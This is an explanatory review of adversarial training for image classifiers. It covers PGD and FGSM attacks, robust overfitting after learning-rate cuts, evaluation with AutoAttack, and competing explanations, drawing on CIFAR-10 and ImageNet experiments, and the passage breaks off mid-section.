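# How the course of adversarial training shapes robustness to unseen attacks

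## What is robust generalization, and what makes an attack unseen?

Adversarial training teaches a neural network to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs. The network trains on the worst altered version of each example that an attack can find, rather than on the original. Robust generalization means that this resistance extends to examples the network never trained on. It is harder to achieve than ordinary generalization, and a network can gain and lose it during training. A network may become steadily harder to fool on its training images while becoming easier to fool on new ones. It may also resist one attack well but fail against a better one.

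### Adversarial examples and threat models

A network receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and returns a score for every class it has learned. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that changes to these numbers too small for a person to notice could alter the network's answer almost at will. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Images crafted against one network also tended to fool others with different numbers of layers or different training data.

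Random changes of the same size rarely have this effect. Most networks in practical use tolerate a lot of random noise, as Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) explain in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of the field. Yet for virtually every image, the decision boundary (the surface where the network's answer changes) lies very close in some direction.

A threat model specifies the set Δ of perturbations δ that an attacker may apply to an input, and so determines which altered inputs can count as adversarial examples. Usually Δ contains every δ whose norm is at most a perturbation radius ε. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single coordinate, so a radius of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every colour value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm measures Euclidean length, so an ℓ2 limit allows a larger change to a few pixels or a tiny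 change to many. Much of the evidence on robust generalization comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, under the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

### One step of adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form, a minimization wrapped around a maximization:

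min over w of E[ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(w, x + δ, y) ]

Here w is the network's weights, x is an input, y is its correct label, ℓ is the loss (a number that is large when the network is confidently wrong), and E is the average over all the data the network might receive. The attack performs the inner maximization, and training performs the outer minimization. If the whole expression is close to zero, no permitted perturbation can do much harm.

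In practice, adversarial training only approximates this objective. It averages over a finite set of examples because nobody has the full distribution, so a model's performance on new examples can differ from its performance on the training set. It also replaces the exact maximum with the largest value an attack can find in reasonable time, so a model can do well against the training attack and badly against a stronger one.

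The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each coordinate, and moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

δₖ₊₁ = clip( δₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(w, x + δₖ, y)), −ε, ε )

The clipping returns each coordinate to the allowed range. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) uses a version called PGD-10, which starts from a random perturbation and takes ten steps of 2/255 within a radius of 8/255. Ten steps in one direction would cover 20/255, so without clipping the perturbation could exceed the radius.

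Such a search is not guaranteed to find the maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher losses, though they granted that isolated higher maxima might exist.

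With the perturbations in hand, the weights move. The training program takes a small batch of examples, perturbs each one, and computes the gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights, holding the perturbations fixed. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization, justifies this for a smooth loss and an exact inner maximum. Neither condition holds strictly for a real network, though Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall consistently all the same. The usual update rule is stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, write as

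vₜ₊₁ = κvₜ + ∇L(wₜ) + ξₜ

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηvₜ₊₁

where L is the average robust loss over the training set, η is the learning rate, v is a running accumulation of past gradients, κ (0.9 in their experiments) sets how slowly that accumulation fades, and ξ is the error that comes from using a batch in place of the whole training set. Then the next batch arrives, and the attack starts afresh against the new weights. All this is expensive. Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, put the cost of PGD training at 3 to 30 times that of standard training, which explains the lasting appeal of one-step attacks.

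### A linear example

A linear classifier with two inputs is small enough to attack by hand. Suppose its weights are w = (2, −1) and it answers +1 whenever the score w·x is positive. The input x = (1, 0.5) has the true label +1, and its score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. Its margin, the label times the score, is therefore also 1.5.

Suppose an attacker may move each coordinate by at most 0.3. The best move lowers the first coordinate, which has a positive weight, and raises the second, which has a negative one. The input becomes (0.7, 0.8) and the margin drops to 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6. The drop of 0.9 equals the limit times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.3 × 3, and the same rule holds for any linear classifier:

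worst-case margin = y(w·x) − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

With a limit of 0.6, the margin becomes 1.5 − 0.6 × 3 = −0.3 and the prediction flips. The margin is zero at a limit of 0.5. FGSM finds the worst perturbation in a single step here because the gradient has the same signs everywhere.

One training step on the perturbed input (0.7, 0.8), using the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−margin)), a learning rate of 0.1 and no accumulated momentum, moves the weights to about (2.025, −0.972). The margin under an attack of size 0.3 rises from 0.6 to 0.640, partly because the sum of the absolute weights, which determines how much an attack of a given size can lower the margin, falls from 3 to 2.996. A step of ordinary training on the clean input would have raised that sum to 3.009 and the margin under attack only to 0.620.

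*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced FGSM and based a general explanation of adversarial examples on this arithmetic. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the attack shifts the score by εmn, although no coordinate moves by more than ε. Random shifts of ±ε mostly cancel, so they move the score by only about εm√n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so if the weights are equal in size, the attack moves the score about 55 times as far as typical random shifts do. In one of the paper's experiments, a linear model distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6%. FGSM with ε = 0.25, on pixel values between 0 and 1, raised the error to 99%.

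This explanation only partly fits deep networks. A network built from standard components is piecewise linear, and the explanation requires an image and its FGSM version to lie on the same linear piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie on different pieces, and that the FGSM direction crosses significantly more pieces than a random direction. The linear case still reliably explains why many tiny changes add up, but it is a poor predictor of how well a single gradient step will work against a deep network.

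### Robust error and the robust generalization gap

The robust loss of a model is its loss on adversarially perturbed inputs. Its robust error is the share of examples it gets wrong under attack, and its robust accuracy is the share it gets right. Under Xu and Zhang's exact definition, an example counts as an error if any permitted perturbation makes the model wrong. Nobody can check every perturbation of an image, so experimenters report the error under a particular attack, and that figure means little unless the reader knows which attack they used.

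Robust training error is this quantity on the training set, and robust test error is the same quantity on examples held back from training. The robust generalization gap is the second minus the first, so

robust test error = robust training error + robust generalization gap

A small gap does not make a model robust, because robust test error is the robust training error plus the gap. A classifier that gives the same answer to every image, on ten equally frequent classes, errs 90% of the time in both training and testing, with or without an attack. Its gap is zero, but it is useless. Mądry and colleagues found that small-capacity networks trained against PGD sometimes settled on one fixed class in this way, even though ordinary training would have given an accurate classifier. A model with a robust training error of 10% and a robust test error of 45% has a gap of 35 points, but it is still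 preferable to one with errors of 50% and 52%. The gap helps explain where the test error comes from. The best-known case of a widening gap is robust overfitting, in which robust test error rises late in training while robust training loss keeps falling.

Theorists usually define the gap with losses instead of error rates, and with the whole data distribution in place of a test set. *Does Order Matter* (2026) takes this route and shows that fitting noise can force a gap to exist. Suppose the labels carry random noise of variance σ², the loss is the squared error, and the model's output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input. Then

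gap ≥ σ² − (√R₀ + Lρ)²

where R₀ is the training loss on clean inputs and ρ is the perturbation radius. The reasoning is short. No model can bring its expected loss on new data below σ², and the bracketed term limits how high the robust training loss can be. A model that fits noisy labels almost perfectly, and whose output barely moves within the radius, must have a gap of nearly σ².

### Three meanings of "unseen"

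Researchers speak of unseen attacks, or of robustness to unseen data, in three situations with different causes.

In the mildest sense of "unseen," only the inputs are new. For example, researchers train a model against PGD on one set of photographs and test it against the same PGD attack on another. This is robust generalization in the strict sense, and the robust generalization gap measures it. Failure in this case comes from the finite training set.

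The attacker may also search harder within the same threat model, looking for more damaging perturbations among those already permitted. Mądry and colleagues trained one of their CIFAR-10 networks against seven-step PGD at ε = 8/255. It classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training, and 45.8% under twenty steps. On the same test images, the stronger search found perturbations that the seven-step attack had missed, which lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%. This loss was modest, but in catastrophic overfitting, a sudden failure of training with one-step attacks, a network loses nearly all its resistance to multi-step attacks.

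Finally, the perturbation may be of a kind that training never included, such as one with a different norm, a larger radius, or a distortion that no norm describes well. The min-max objective guarantees nothing here, because its inner maximum ranges only over Δ. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, assembled a suite of attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The defences of the day had not been trained against these attacks, four of which were newly designed, and gave little robustness to them. Bai and colleagues call this situation "generalization on unseen attacks" and treat adversarially robust generalization, which concerns new inputs, as a separate problem.

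A drop in robust accuracy may combine all three. If a network scores well on its training images under PGD-10 but poorly on test images under a stronger attack, the cause could be too little data, a weak training attack, or both. Separating these causes requires a comparison that changes one thing at a time.

### Why weak attacks flatter a model

A successful attack proves that a model is vulnerable at that input, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the model is robust there, because the search may have missed an adversarial example. Robust accuracy under any one attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. In the linear example with a perturbation limit of 0.6, an attacker who moves only the first coordinate reduces the margin from 1.5 to 0.3 and concludes that the classifier is safe, even though moving both coordinates would change its prediction.

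*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces PGD's less obvious failures to two sources. The first is the fixed step size, which can leave the search stuck at a mediocre value however many steps it takes. The second is the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classifiers. For example, a network might give three classes raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, where the first class is correct. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 changes none of its predictions, but it brings the probability of the correct class so close to 1 that the computed gradient is exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, so the network looks robust even though it is no harder to fool than before.

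AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed as a remedy, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an example as broken if any of them succeeds:

- A version of PGD that starts with a step of 2ε, halves the step when progress stalls, and then restarts from the best point so far. It maximizes the cross-entropy loss.
- The same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. This divides the lead of the correct class by the distance between the highest and third-highest scores. For the scores above the loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5, and multiplying the scores by 1,000 leaves it at −0.5.
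- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.
- Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients, so that a vanishing gradient cannot stop it.

Croce and Hein ran this suite on 49 published models with deterministic defences. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. The largest drop on CIFAR-10 was from 66.9% to 26.93%. A model from Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%, and scored higher than several later defences that had been reported as more robust. A claim about how training affects robustness is therefore more reliable if it holds under AutoAttack than if it rests on PGD-10 alone.

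Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, and stronger attacks sometimes exist. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 defences that lists each model's best known accuracy beside its AutoAttack accuracy. A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical certificate. One handwritten-digit classifier in Croce and Hein's comparison had a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true value lies between the two. Bounds this close are rare for large image classifiers.

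### Quantities that change during training

Some explanations of robust generalization rely on learning-rate decay, a planned cut in the learning rate η. After the cut, the same gradient moves the weights less. Rice et al. and Xu and Zhang both use a common CIFAR-10 schedule, in which η starts at 0.1, then drops to 0.01 at epoch 100 and to 0.001 at epoch 150, where an epoch is one pass through the training set.

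The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and its eigenvalues measure curvature. Near a point where the gradient is zero, moving the weights a distance s along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about λs²/2. A move of 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.5 if λ is 100 and 0.005 if λ is 1. The full matrix is too large to compute for networks with millions of weights, so Xu and Zhang estimate only the twenty largest eigenvalues.

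Gradient noise, the term ξ in the update rule, is the difference between the gradient on a batch and the gradient on the whole training set. A batch of 128 contains about a quarter of one percent of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so the two gradients can differ considerably. The noise averages out over many batches, but it keeps the weights fluctuating, and the fluctuations are larger when the learning rate is high.

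### Robust and non-robust features

Robustness depends on what the network learns as well as how its weights change. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. For labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if E[y·f(x)] is positive, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. A useful feature is robust if this expectation stays positive when an attacker picks the worst permitted perturbation for each input, and non-robust if it doesn't.

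A numerical example shows why a network would rely on such features. If 1,000 inputs each equal 0.1 times the label plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, any one of them barely predicts the label, but their average predicts it correctly about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every input by 0.3 changes the average signal from 0.1 to −0.2, which makes the classifier wrong almost always. An input that carried 0.8 times the label would keep a signal of 0.5 under the same attack. Ordinary training does not specifically favor this second kind of feature, but adversarial training does because its loss includes the attack.

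To show that real images contain non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. Every new label looks wrong to a person, but a new network trained on these images classified ordinary test images well, so the small perturbations must have carried patterns that help classify real images. They also built a training set that kept only the features an adversarially trained network relied on. Standard training on that set produced some robustness without using any attacks during that training.

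Researchers dispute how much these experiments explain. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general, arguing that if they were, a network should learn good representations from them alone. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the second experiment and found a robust accuracy of 2.0% at ε = 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They attribute the gap to non-robust features that remained in the supposedly robust images.

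Crawford and colleagues also distinguish adversarial examples that exploit no feature of the data. These "adversarial bugs" exploit blind spots specific to one set of weights. To detect such bugs, the researchers train four more copies of the network from different random starting points and check whether the perturbation also changes the copies' answers. Against a standard network, weak attacks relied considerably on bugs, while stronger ones mostly manipulated non-robust features. Adversarial training protected against both at small radii. A gain in robustness during training may therefore mean that the network has come to rely on more robust features, or only that it has fewer blind spots.

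## What happens to training and test robustness over a training run?

To follow a training run, researchers save a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, after every epoch and attack each copy on both training and test images. On the common 200-epoch schedule for CIFAR-10, robustness on both sets of images improves more and more slowly during the first hundred epochs until it plateaus, then jumps when the learning rate drops tenfold. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained an 18-layer network this way at ε = 8/255. Its robust test accuracy was 36.9% after ten epochs and peaked at 47.8% at epoch 108. After that, robust training error kept falling, but robust test accuracy sank to 42.5% by the end of the run.

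The robust generalization gap starts to widen long before robust test accuracy falls. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) plots the gap for CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes, and for Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. On both, the gap grew during the whole run. Robust test accuracy rose for the first hundred epochs, but robust training accuracy rose faster. Robust test accuracy began to fall only after the learning rate was cut at epoch 100, then rose slightly at the second cut and levelled off. A widening gap is therefore not enough to show that training has gone on too long.

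### The size of the decline

Rice and colleagues discovered this pattern by training past the point where others had stopped. They recorded robust test error after every epoch and compared its lowest value with its average over the last five epochs. They used the same training schedule for CIFAR-100 as for CIFAR-10. Most of their networks had 18 layers, but for the ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10 they used a much wider network to match earlier work. The attack took ten PGD steps on every dataset except ImageNet.

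| Dataset | Norm and radius | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 |
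| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 63.0% | 94.8% | 31.8 |

Robust test error rose in every row. The CIFAR-100 network under the ℓ∞ attack lost fewer points of robust accuracy than the CIFAR-10 network, but it started lower and lost a larger share. Its robust accuracy fell from 28.1% to 21.4%, a loss of almost a quarter, while the CIFAR-10 network lost about a seventh.

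The ImageNet rows deserve less weight than their size suggests. Rice and colleagues continued training published models instead of starting from scratch, and the ℓ∞ error first fell from 66.4% to 62.7%, then climbed to 85.5%. That final figure has a standard deviation of 8.87 points across the last five epochs, compared with less than half a point for every SVHN and CIFAR row. The paper also gives three different values for the ℓ2 radius (76/255, 128/255 and 3), so that row is hard to compare with anything else. Error on clean images rose too, from 37.0% to 50.5% in the ℓ∞ run, so these networks were getting worse at the task in general.

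On CIFAR-10, the damage was specific to robustness. Between the best checkpoint and the end of the ℓ∞ run, error on clean test images fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) shows the same split in individual test images that withstood the attack at the best checkpoint but not at the last one. The final network still classified these images correctly without perturbation, but its accuracy on them dropped steeply as the perturbation grew. Accuracy near zero at the full radius is expected, because the images were selected for failing there, so the more informative result is that the clean predictions stayed correct.

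Other training methods show the same decline. With FGSM as the training attack, robust test error on CIFAR-10 rose from a best of 53.7% to 59.8% at the end of training, even though Rice and colleagues had reduced the attack's step size to prevent catastrophic overfitting. They treat robust overfitting as separate from catastrophic overfitting because it appears under the same attack used in training, and only on held-out images.

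### Early stopping and the comparison with TRADES

The best checkpoint comes soon after the first learning-rate cut, so the simplest remedy is early stopping. This means measuring robustness on held-out images during training and keeping the checkpoint with the best score instead of the last one.

This step changed the ranking of training methods. TRADES, which a group led by Hongyang Zhang introduced in 2019, adds a penalty to the clean loss for how much an attack changes the network's output. The weight on the penalty sets the balance between clean and robust error. The group reported a robust test error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, and many researchers considered this a substantial advance over PGD training. Rice and colleagues found that this result depended on when training stopped. The public TRADES code cut the learning rate at epoch 75 and finished at epoch 76, just as the error dipped.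 When they ran TRADES to convergence, its robust test error rose from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 50.6% at the end.

Rice and colleagues then selected the best checkpoint from PGD training as well. With the architecture and 20-step attack that the TRADES group had used, this checkpoint had a robust test error of 42.3%, slightly below the 43.4% reported for TRADES. Under their own, somewhat stronger attack, the errors were 43.2% for PGD training and 45.0% for TRADES. The apparent advantage of TRADES had come largely from when training was stopped. Rice and colleagues extend this conclusion to virtually all the improvements on PGD training published up to then, though they directly compared only TRADES.

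Both results in that comparison come from checkpoints chosen on the test set, so they look slightly too good: the lowest of 200 noisy measurements tends to lie below the true error of its checkpoint. Proper early stopping uses a validation set, which is a group of images used for neither training nor the final test. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images for this purpose and trained one of the smaller, 18-layer networks. The checkpoint they chose on the validation set had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint on the test set. The 1,000 images were enough even though a sample of that size has a standard error of about 1.6 points when the error is near 47%. All checkpoints are measured on the same images, so they share much of the sampling error, and the shared part doesn't affect their order.

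A bias of 0.2 points is trivial compared with a decline of 8 points, but not compared with the differences between current methods. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) proposes a fast training method whose accuracy under AutoAttack is 0.46 and 0.35 points above those of two earlier fast methods. The benchmark it follows selects checkpoints by PGD-10 accuracy on validation images before running AutoAttack on the test set. *ExGrad* (2026) instead selects the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy on the test set. It applies this rule to every method, which removes some of the unfairness, but a method whose test accuracy fluctuates more between checkpoints still gains more from having its peak selected.

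### Schedules, penalties and altered images

An obvious suspicion is that the abrupt tenfold cut causes the trouble. Rice and colleagues tried four gentler schedules on CIFAR-10:

- A staircase that lowered the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 in steps of 0.01, with 50 epochs on each step.
- A straight-line decrease from 0.1 to 0.01 between epochs 100 and 150.
- A cosine curve from 0.1 to zero over 200 epochs.
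- A cyclic schedule that climbed to 0.2 and then fell back to zero.

The test curves became smoother, but robust overfitting remained. The best checkpoint from each of these schedules was also worse than the best from the abrupt schedule. Unusually, the cyclic schedule reached its best checkpoint near the end of training, but stretching it to 300 epochs made both its best and final checkpoints worse.

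Moving the abrupt schedule's learning rate cut from epoch 100 to epoch 60, 70, 80 or 90 changed the lowest test error only slightly, from 46.7% to between 46.9% and 47.4%. The size of the learning rate mattered more. Cutting the rate to 0.006 instead of 0.01 lowered the best error to 46.0%, while cutting it only to 0.05 raised the error to 49.3%. Starting at 0.5 instead of 0.1 raised the error to 51.0%. Test error still rose after the best checkpoint in the tuned runs.

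Test robustness can also decline without a cut in the learning rate. On SVHN, where training started at a learning rate of 0.01, robust test error began to rise before any cut, and under the ℓ2 attack it did so after only nine epochs. Rice and colleagues suggest that the starting rate was already low enough for robust overfitting to set in. There are several competing explanations for why a low learning rate should have this effect.

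A short enough run can end near peak robustness. With FGSM training and a cyclic schedule of 50 epochs, the final robust test error was 53.22%, about the same as the best checkpoint of the 200-epoch run. This amounts to early stopping decided in advance, because someone still has to find the right length. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) compares runs of 50, 100, 200 and 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 and reports no benefit from longer runs. Going from 200 to 400 epochs lowered robust accuracy by 0.64 points.

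Standard remedies for ordinary overfitting did less than early stopping. An ℓ1 penalty adds the sum of the absolute weights to the loss, and an ℓ2 penalty adds the sum of their squares, so both discourage large weights. Cutout blanks a square patch of each training image. Mixup replaces training images with weighted averages of two images and averages their labels in the same proportion. Rice and colleagues tuned the strength of each on the 18-layer network, with these results:

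| Method | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on validation images | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |

In the early-stopping row, "final" means the checkpoint chosen on the validation set. The final value for the ℓ2 penalty is uncertain because an appendix gives 51.4%, but the 8.8-point difference printed beside it fits 55.2%.

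Cutout and mixup limited how far robustness fell after its peak but did not improve the peak much. The lowest test errors for cutout, mixup and the ℓ2 penalty are all within 0.4 points of the plain network's 46.7%, which is too little to establish an improvement. Mixup came closest to stopping the decline, with a test error that fluctuated a lot but drifted downward throughout training. Very strong ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties removed robust overfitting entirely, but they did so by making the networks fit the training images badly, so the training and test curves coincided at a higher final error.

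Rice and colleagues also varied network width and added unlabelled images. Wider networks had lower robust test error, but their test robustness still declined after its peak. The unlabelled images were the only addition that clearly improved on early stopping.

### Recent replications

Later work with other code and optimizers found the same pattern. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, repeats the basic experiment with an 18-layer network trained on ten-step PGD and tested on twenty-step PGD. Robust test accuracy spiked just after the cut at epoch 100 and then dropped.

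*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) replaces SGD with Muon, an optimizer that rebalances each update to a weight matrix so that a few directions do not dominate it. The experiments train networks against attacks in several norms and count an image as correct only if the network withstands all of them. By epochs 10 to 15, Muon had reached about 40–44% on this measure, compared with 25–35% for SGD and 30–38% for AdamW, another widely used optimizer. Muon's robustness still declined late in training, so faster progress on the training objective evidently does not by itself prevent robust overfitting.

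Xu and Zhang ran standard and adversarial training for 200 epochs each, with the same 18-layer architecture, batch size and learning-rate cuts. In the adversarial run, robust test error rose between the two cuts and further after the second. Clean test error in the standard run showed no comparable rise. Because the runs differ in both training method and error measure, this comparison alone cannot separate the two effects. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reports that in adversarially trained networks, clean accuracy keeps improving on both training and test images while robust test accuracy falls, which agrees with the CIFAR-10 figures from Rice and colleagues. So adversarial training past the peak in robust test accuracy need not harm generalization to clean images.

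Xu and Zhang found that robust test performance deteriorated more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, in line with the proportional losses in Rice and colleagues' table. The late decline was also stronger with larger batches.

### Where the decline is weak or absent

How far robust test accuracy falls after its peak depends heavily on the perturbation radius. Wei and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with ε of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255. The decline was most severe at the larger radii and barely visible at 2/255. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) also found no robust overfitting with TRADES when the radius was small. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) ties the decline to strong training attacks. These results are consistent with robust overfitting coming from the adversarial part of the objective, since training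 at a radius of zero is standard training.

The trend appears to reverse above a radius of 8/255. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, robust test accuracy fell from a peak of 47.8% to 42.5% at 8/255, from 38.7% to 34.1% at 12/255, and from 31.3% to 28.1% at 16/255. They conclude from the shrinking drops (5.3, 4.6 and 3.2 points) that very large radii weaken robust overfitting. But peak accuracy is also lower at larger radii, and the drops are 11%, 12% and 10% of the peak, so the results fit a roughly constant proportional loss just as well.

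The norm and the dataset matter too. Under ℓ2 attacks, Rice and colleagues measured a rise in error of only 1.2 points on SVHN and 2.7 on CIFAR-10. These attacks caused lower errors than their ℓ∞ counterparts, which suggests they were milder, so the small rises may be another case of the radius effect. This explanation fits CIFAR-100 less well, because its ℓ2 attack was also milder but error still rose by 5.7 points, nearly as much as under ℓ∞.

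Some training recipes avoid the decline even at 8/255. The 2025 thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes BETA, a method in which the attack has a different objective from the one the network minimizes. BETA's last checkpoint performed about as well as its best. The usual methods matched BETA at their best checkpoints, so its advantage was that it did not need early stopping. Training on much more data can also remove most or all of the decline, as *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports for 20 million generated images.

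*AdvFunMatch* (2023) reports an especially long run, of 1,000 epochs, without robust overfitting. An 18-layer network was trained to match a teacher network's outputs on images altered by strong random transformations. Robust test accuracy showed no late decline and ended higher than after 300 epochs, reaching 58.30% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Both the labels and the images differ from those in plain PGD training, so the result does not show which change prevented the decline. It does show that training for many epochs is not enough on its own to cause robust overfitting.

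## Why does test robustness fall after the learning rate is cut?

The decline starts so soon after the first learning-rate cut that the cut probably changes what the network can learn. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) explains the change by treating adversarial training as a game between a trainer (SGD) and an attacker (PGD). At a constant learning rate of 0.1, the two reach a balance, and robust accuracy stays roughly level. Cutting the learning rate upsets this balance because it makes the trainer better at fitting individual examples but does not strengthen the attacker.

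Ordinary training uses similar recipes and the same loss yet hardly overfits, so the attacker matters here. Wang and colleagues argue that explanations borrowed from ordinary training, such as memorization of random labels, cannot account for this difference.

### How a network could learn a false mapping

Suppose PGD perturbs a training image of a dog with faint patterns that usually accompany cats, and the network classifies it as "cat." These patterns are non-robust features of the cat class. At a high learning rate, the network cannot fit these patterns, so it classifies the perturbed image correctly only if the robust evidence for "dog" outweighs them.

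After the learning rate is cut, smaller weight updates let the network fit more complicated decision boundaries around individual training images. When an attack adds cat patterns to a training image of a dog, the network learns to classify the image as "dog" anyway, and robust training accuracy rises. But the network now uses some cat patterns as evidence for "dog," which Wang and colleagues call a false mapping.

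The harm appears when someone attacks a new photograph of a cat. Before the learning rate was cut, the attack had to add patterns from another class. Afterwards, the model counts the cat's own patterns towards "dog," so the attack can strengthen them instead. This perturbation is easier to find because the image already contains the patterns.

The false mapping cannot apply to every image. If cat patterns always counted strongly towards "dog," the network would misclassify unperturbed cats. But in Rice and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy held steady while robust accuracy fell.

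Another obstacle is that training can reverse the weight on a non-robust feature instead of removing it, as a linear example shows. Suppose the margin for the correct class is 1 + wt, where the 1 comes from robust features, t is the strength of the class's own non-robust features, and w is the weight on them. On average t is 0.1, and an attack can shift it by 0.3 either way. With w = 1, the attack lowers t to −0.2 and the margin to 0.8. If the trainer treats these perturbed images as fixed, changing w to −1 appears to raise the margin to 1.2. But the next attack raises t to 0.4, and the margin drops to 0.6. With w = 0, the margin would have stayed at 1.

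Balcan et al. (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that alternating best responses in this way may never converge, even for a linear classifier. Their game has a unique Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. The classifier at that equilibrium is robust, but training may not reach it.

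A deep network could escape the cycle on its training set by tying the false mapping to particular images. This reading fits Wang and colleagues' formal definition, under which a feature is falsely memorized if the network can use it robustly on the training images after the cut but not before. An attack can still reverse the feature on new images.

The explanation also assumes that PGD inserts real features of the wrong class, which Wang and colleagues tested by adapting the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. They took the perturbed training images that fooled an adversarially trained network, labelled each with the network's wrong answer, and continued with ordinary training. The network reached more than 55% accuracy on unperturbed test images, while a control run with random labels fell to about 10%, the level of guessing. The inserted patterns therefore carried information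 about the wrong class. The test used an attack radius of 16/255, twice the usual limit, because a network at epoch 1,000 still classified 94.67% of its training images correctly under the usual attack, leaving too few errors to train on.

### Experiments that changed the training

The clearest evidence comes from experiments that changed only the learning rate schedule. In runs without a cut, robust test accuracy did not decline. When Wang and colleagues cut the rate at different epochs, the decline always began at the cut. They also varied the size of the cut at epoch 100, dividing the learning rate by factors from 1 (no cut) to 20, and larger factors produced steadily more overfitting. These experiments establish that lowering the rate causes the decline in this setting, but they do not show what the network learns afterwards.

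Wang and colleagues next kept the schedule fixed and varied the training attack, from no perturbation to 25 PGD steps within a radius of 20/255. Overfitting grew with the radius up to about 10/255 and then shrank. They reason that a weak attack inserts few non-robust features, so memorizing them does little harm. A very strong attack, they argue, inserts more than even the strengthened trainer can fit.

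A second experiment keeps the test attack at 8/255 and strengthens the training attack only after the learning rate cut, which avoids the problem of lower peak accuracy at large radii. The figures below are for a weight average of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, which is a second copy of the network whose weights are a moving average of the weights during training.

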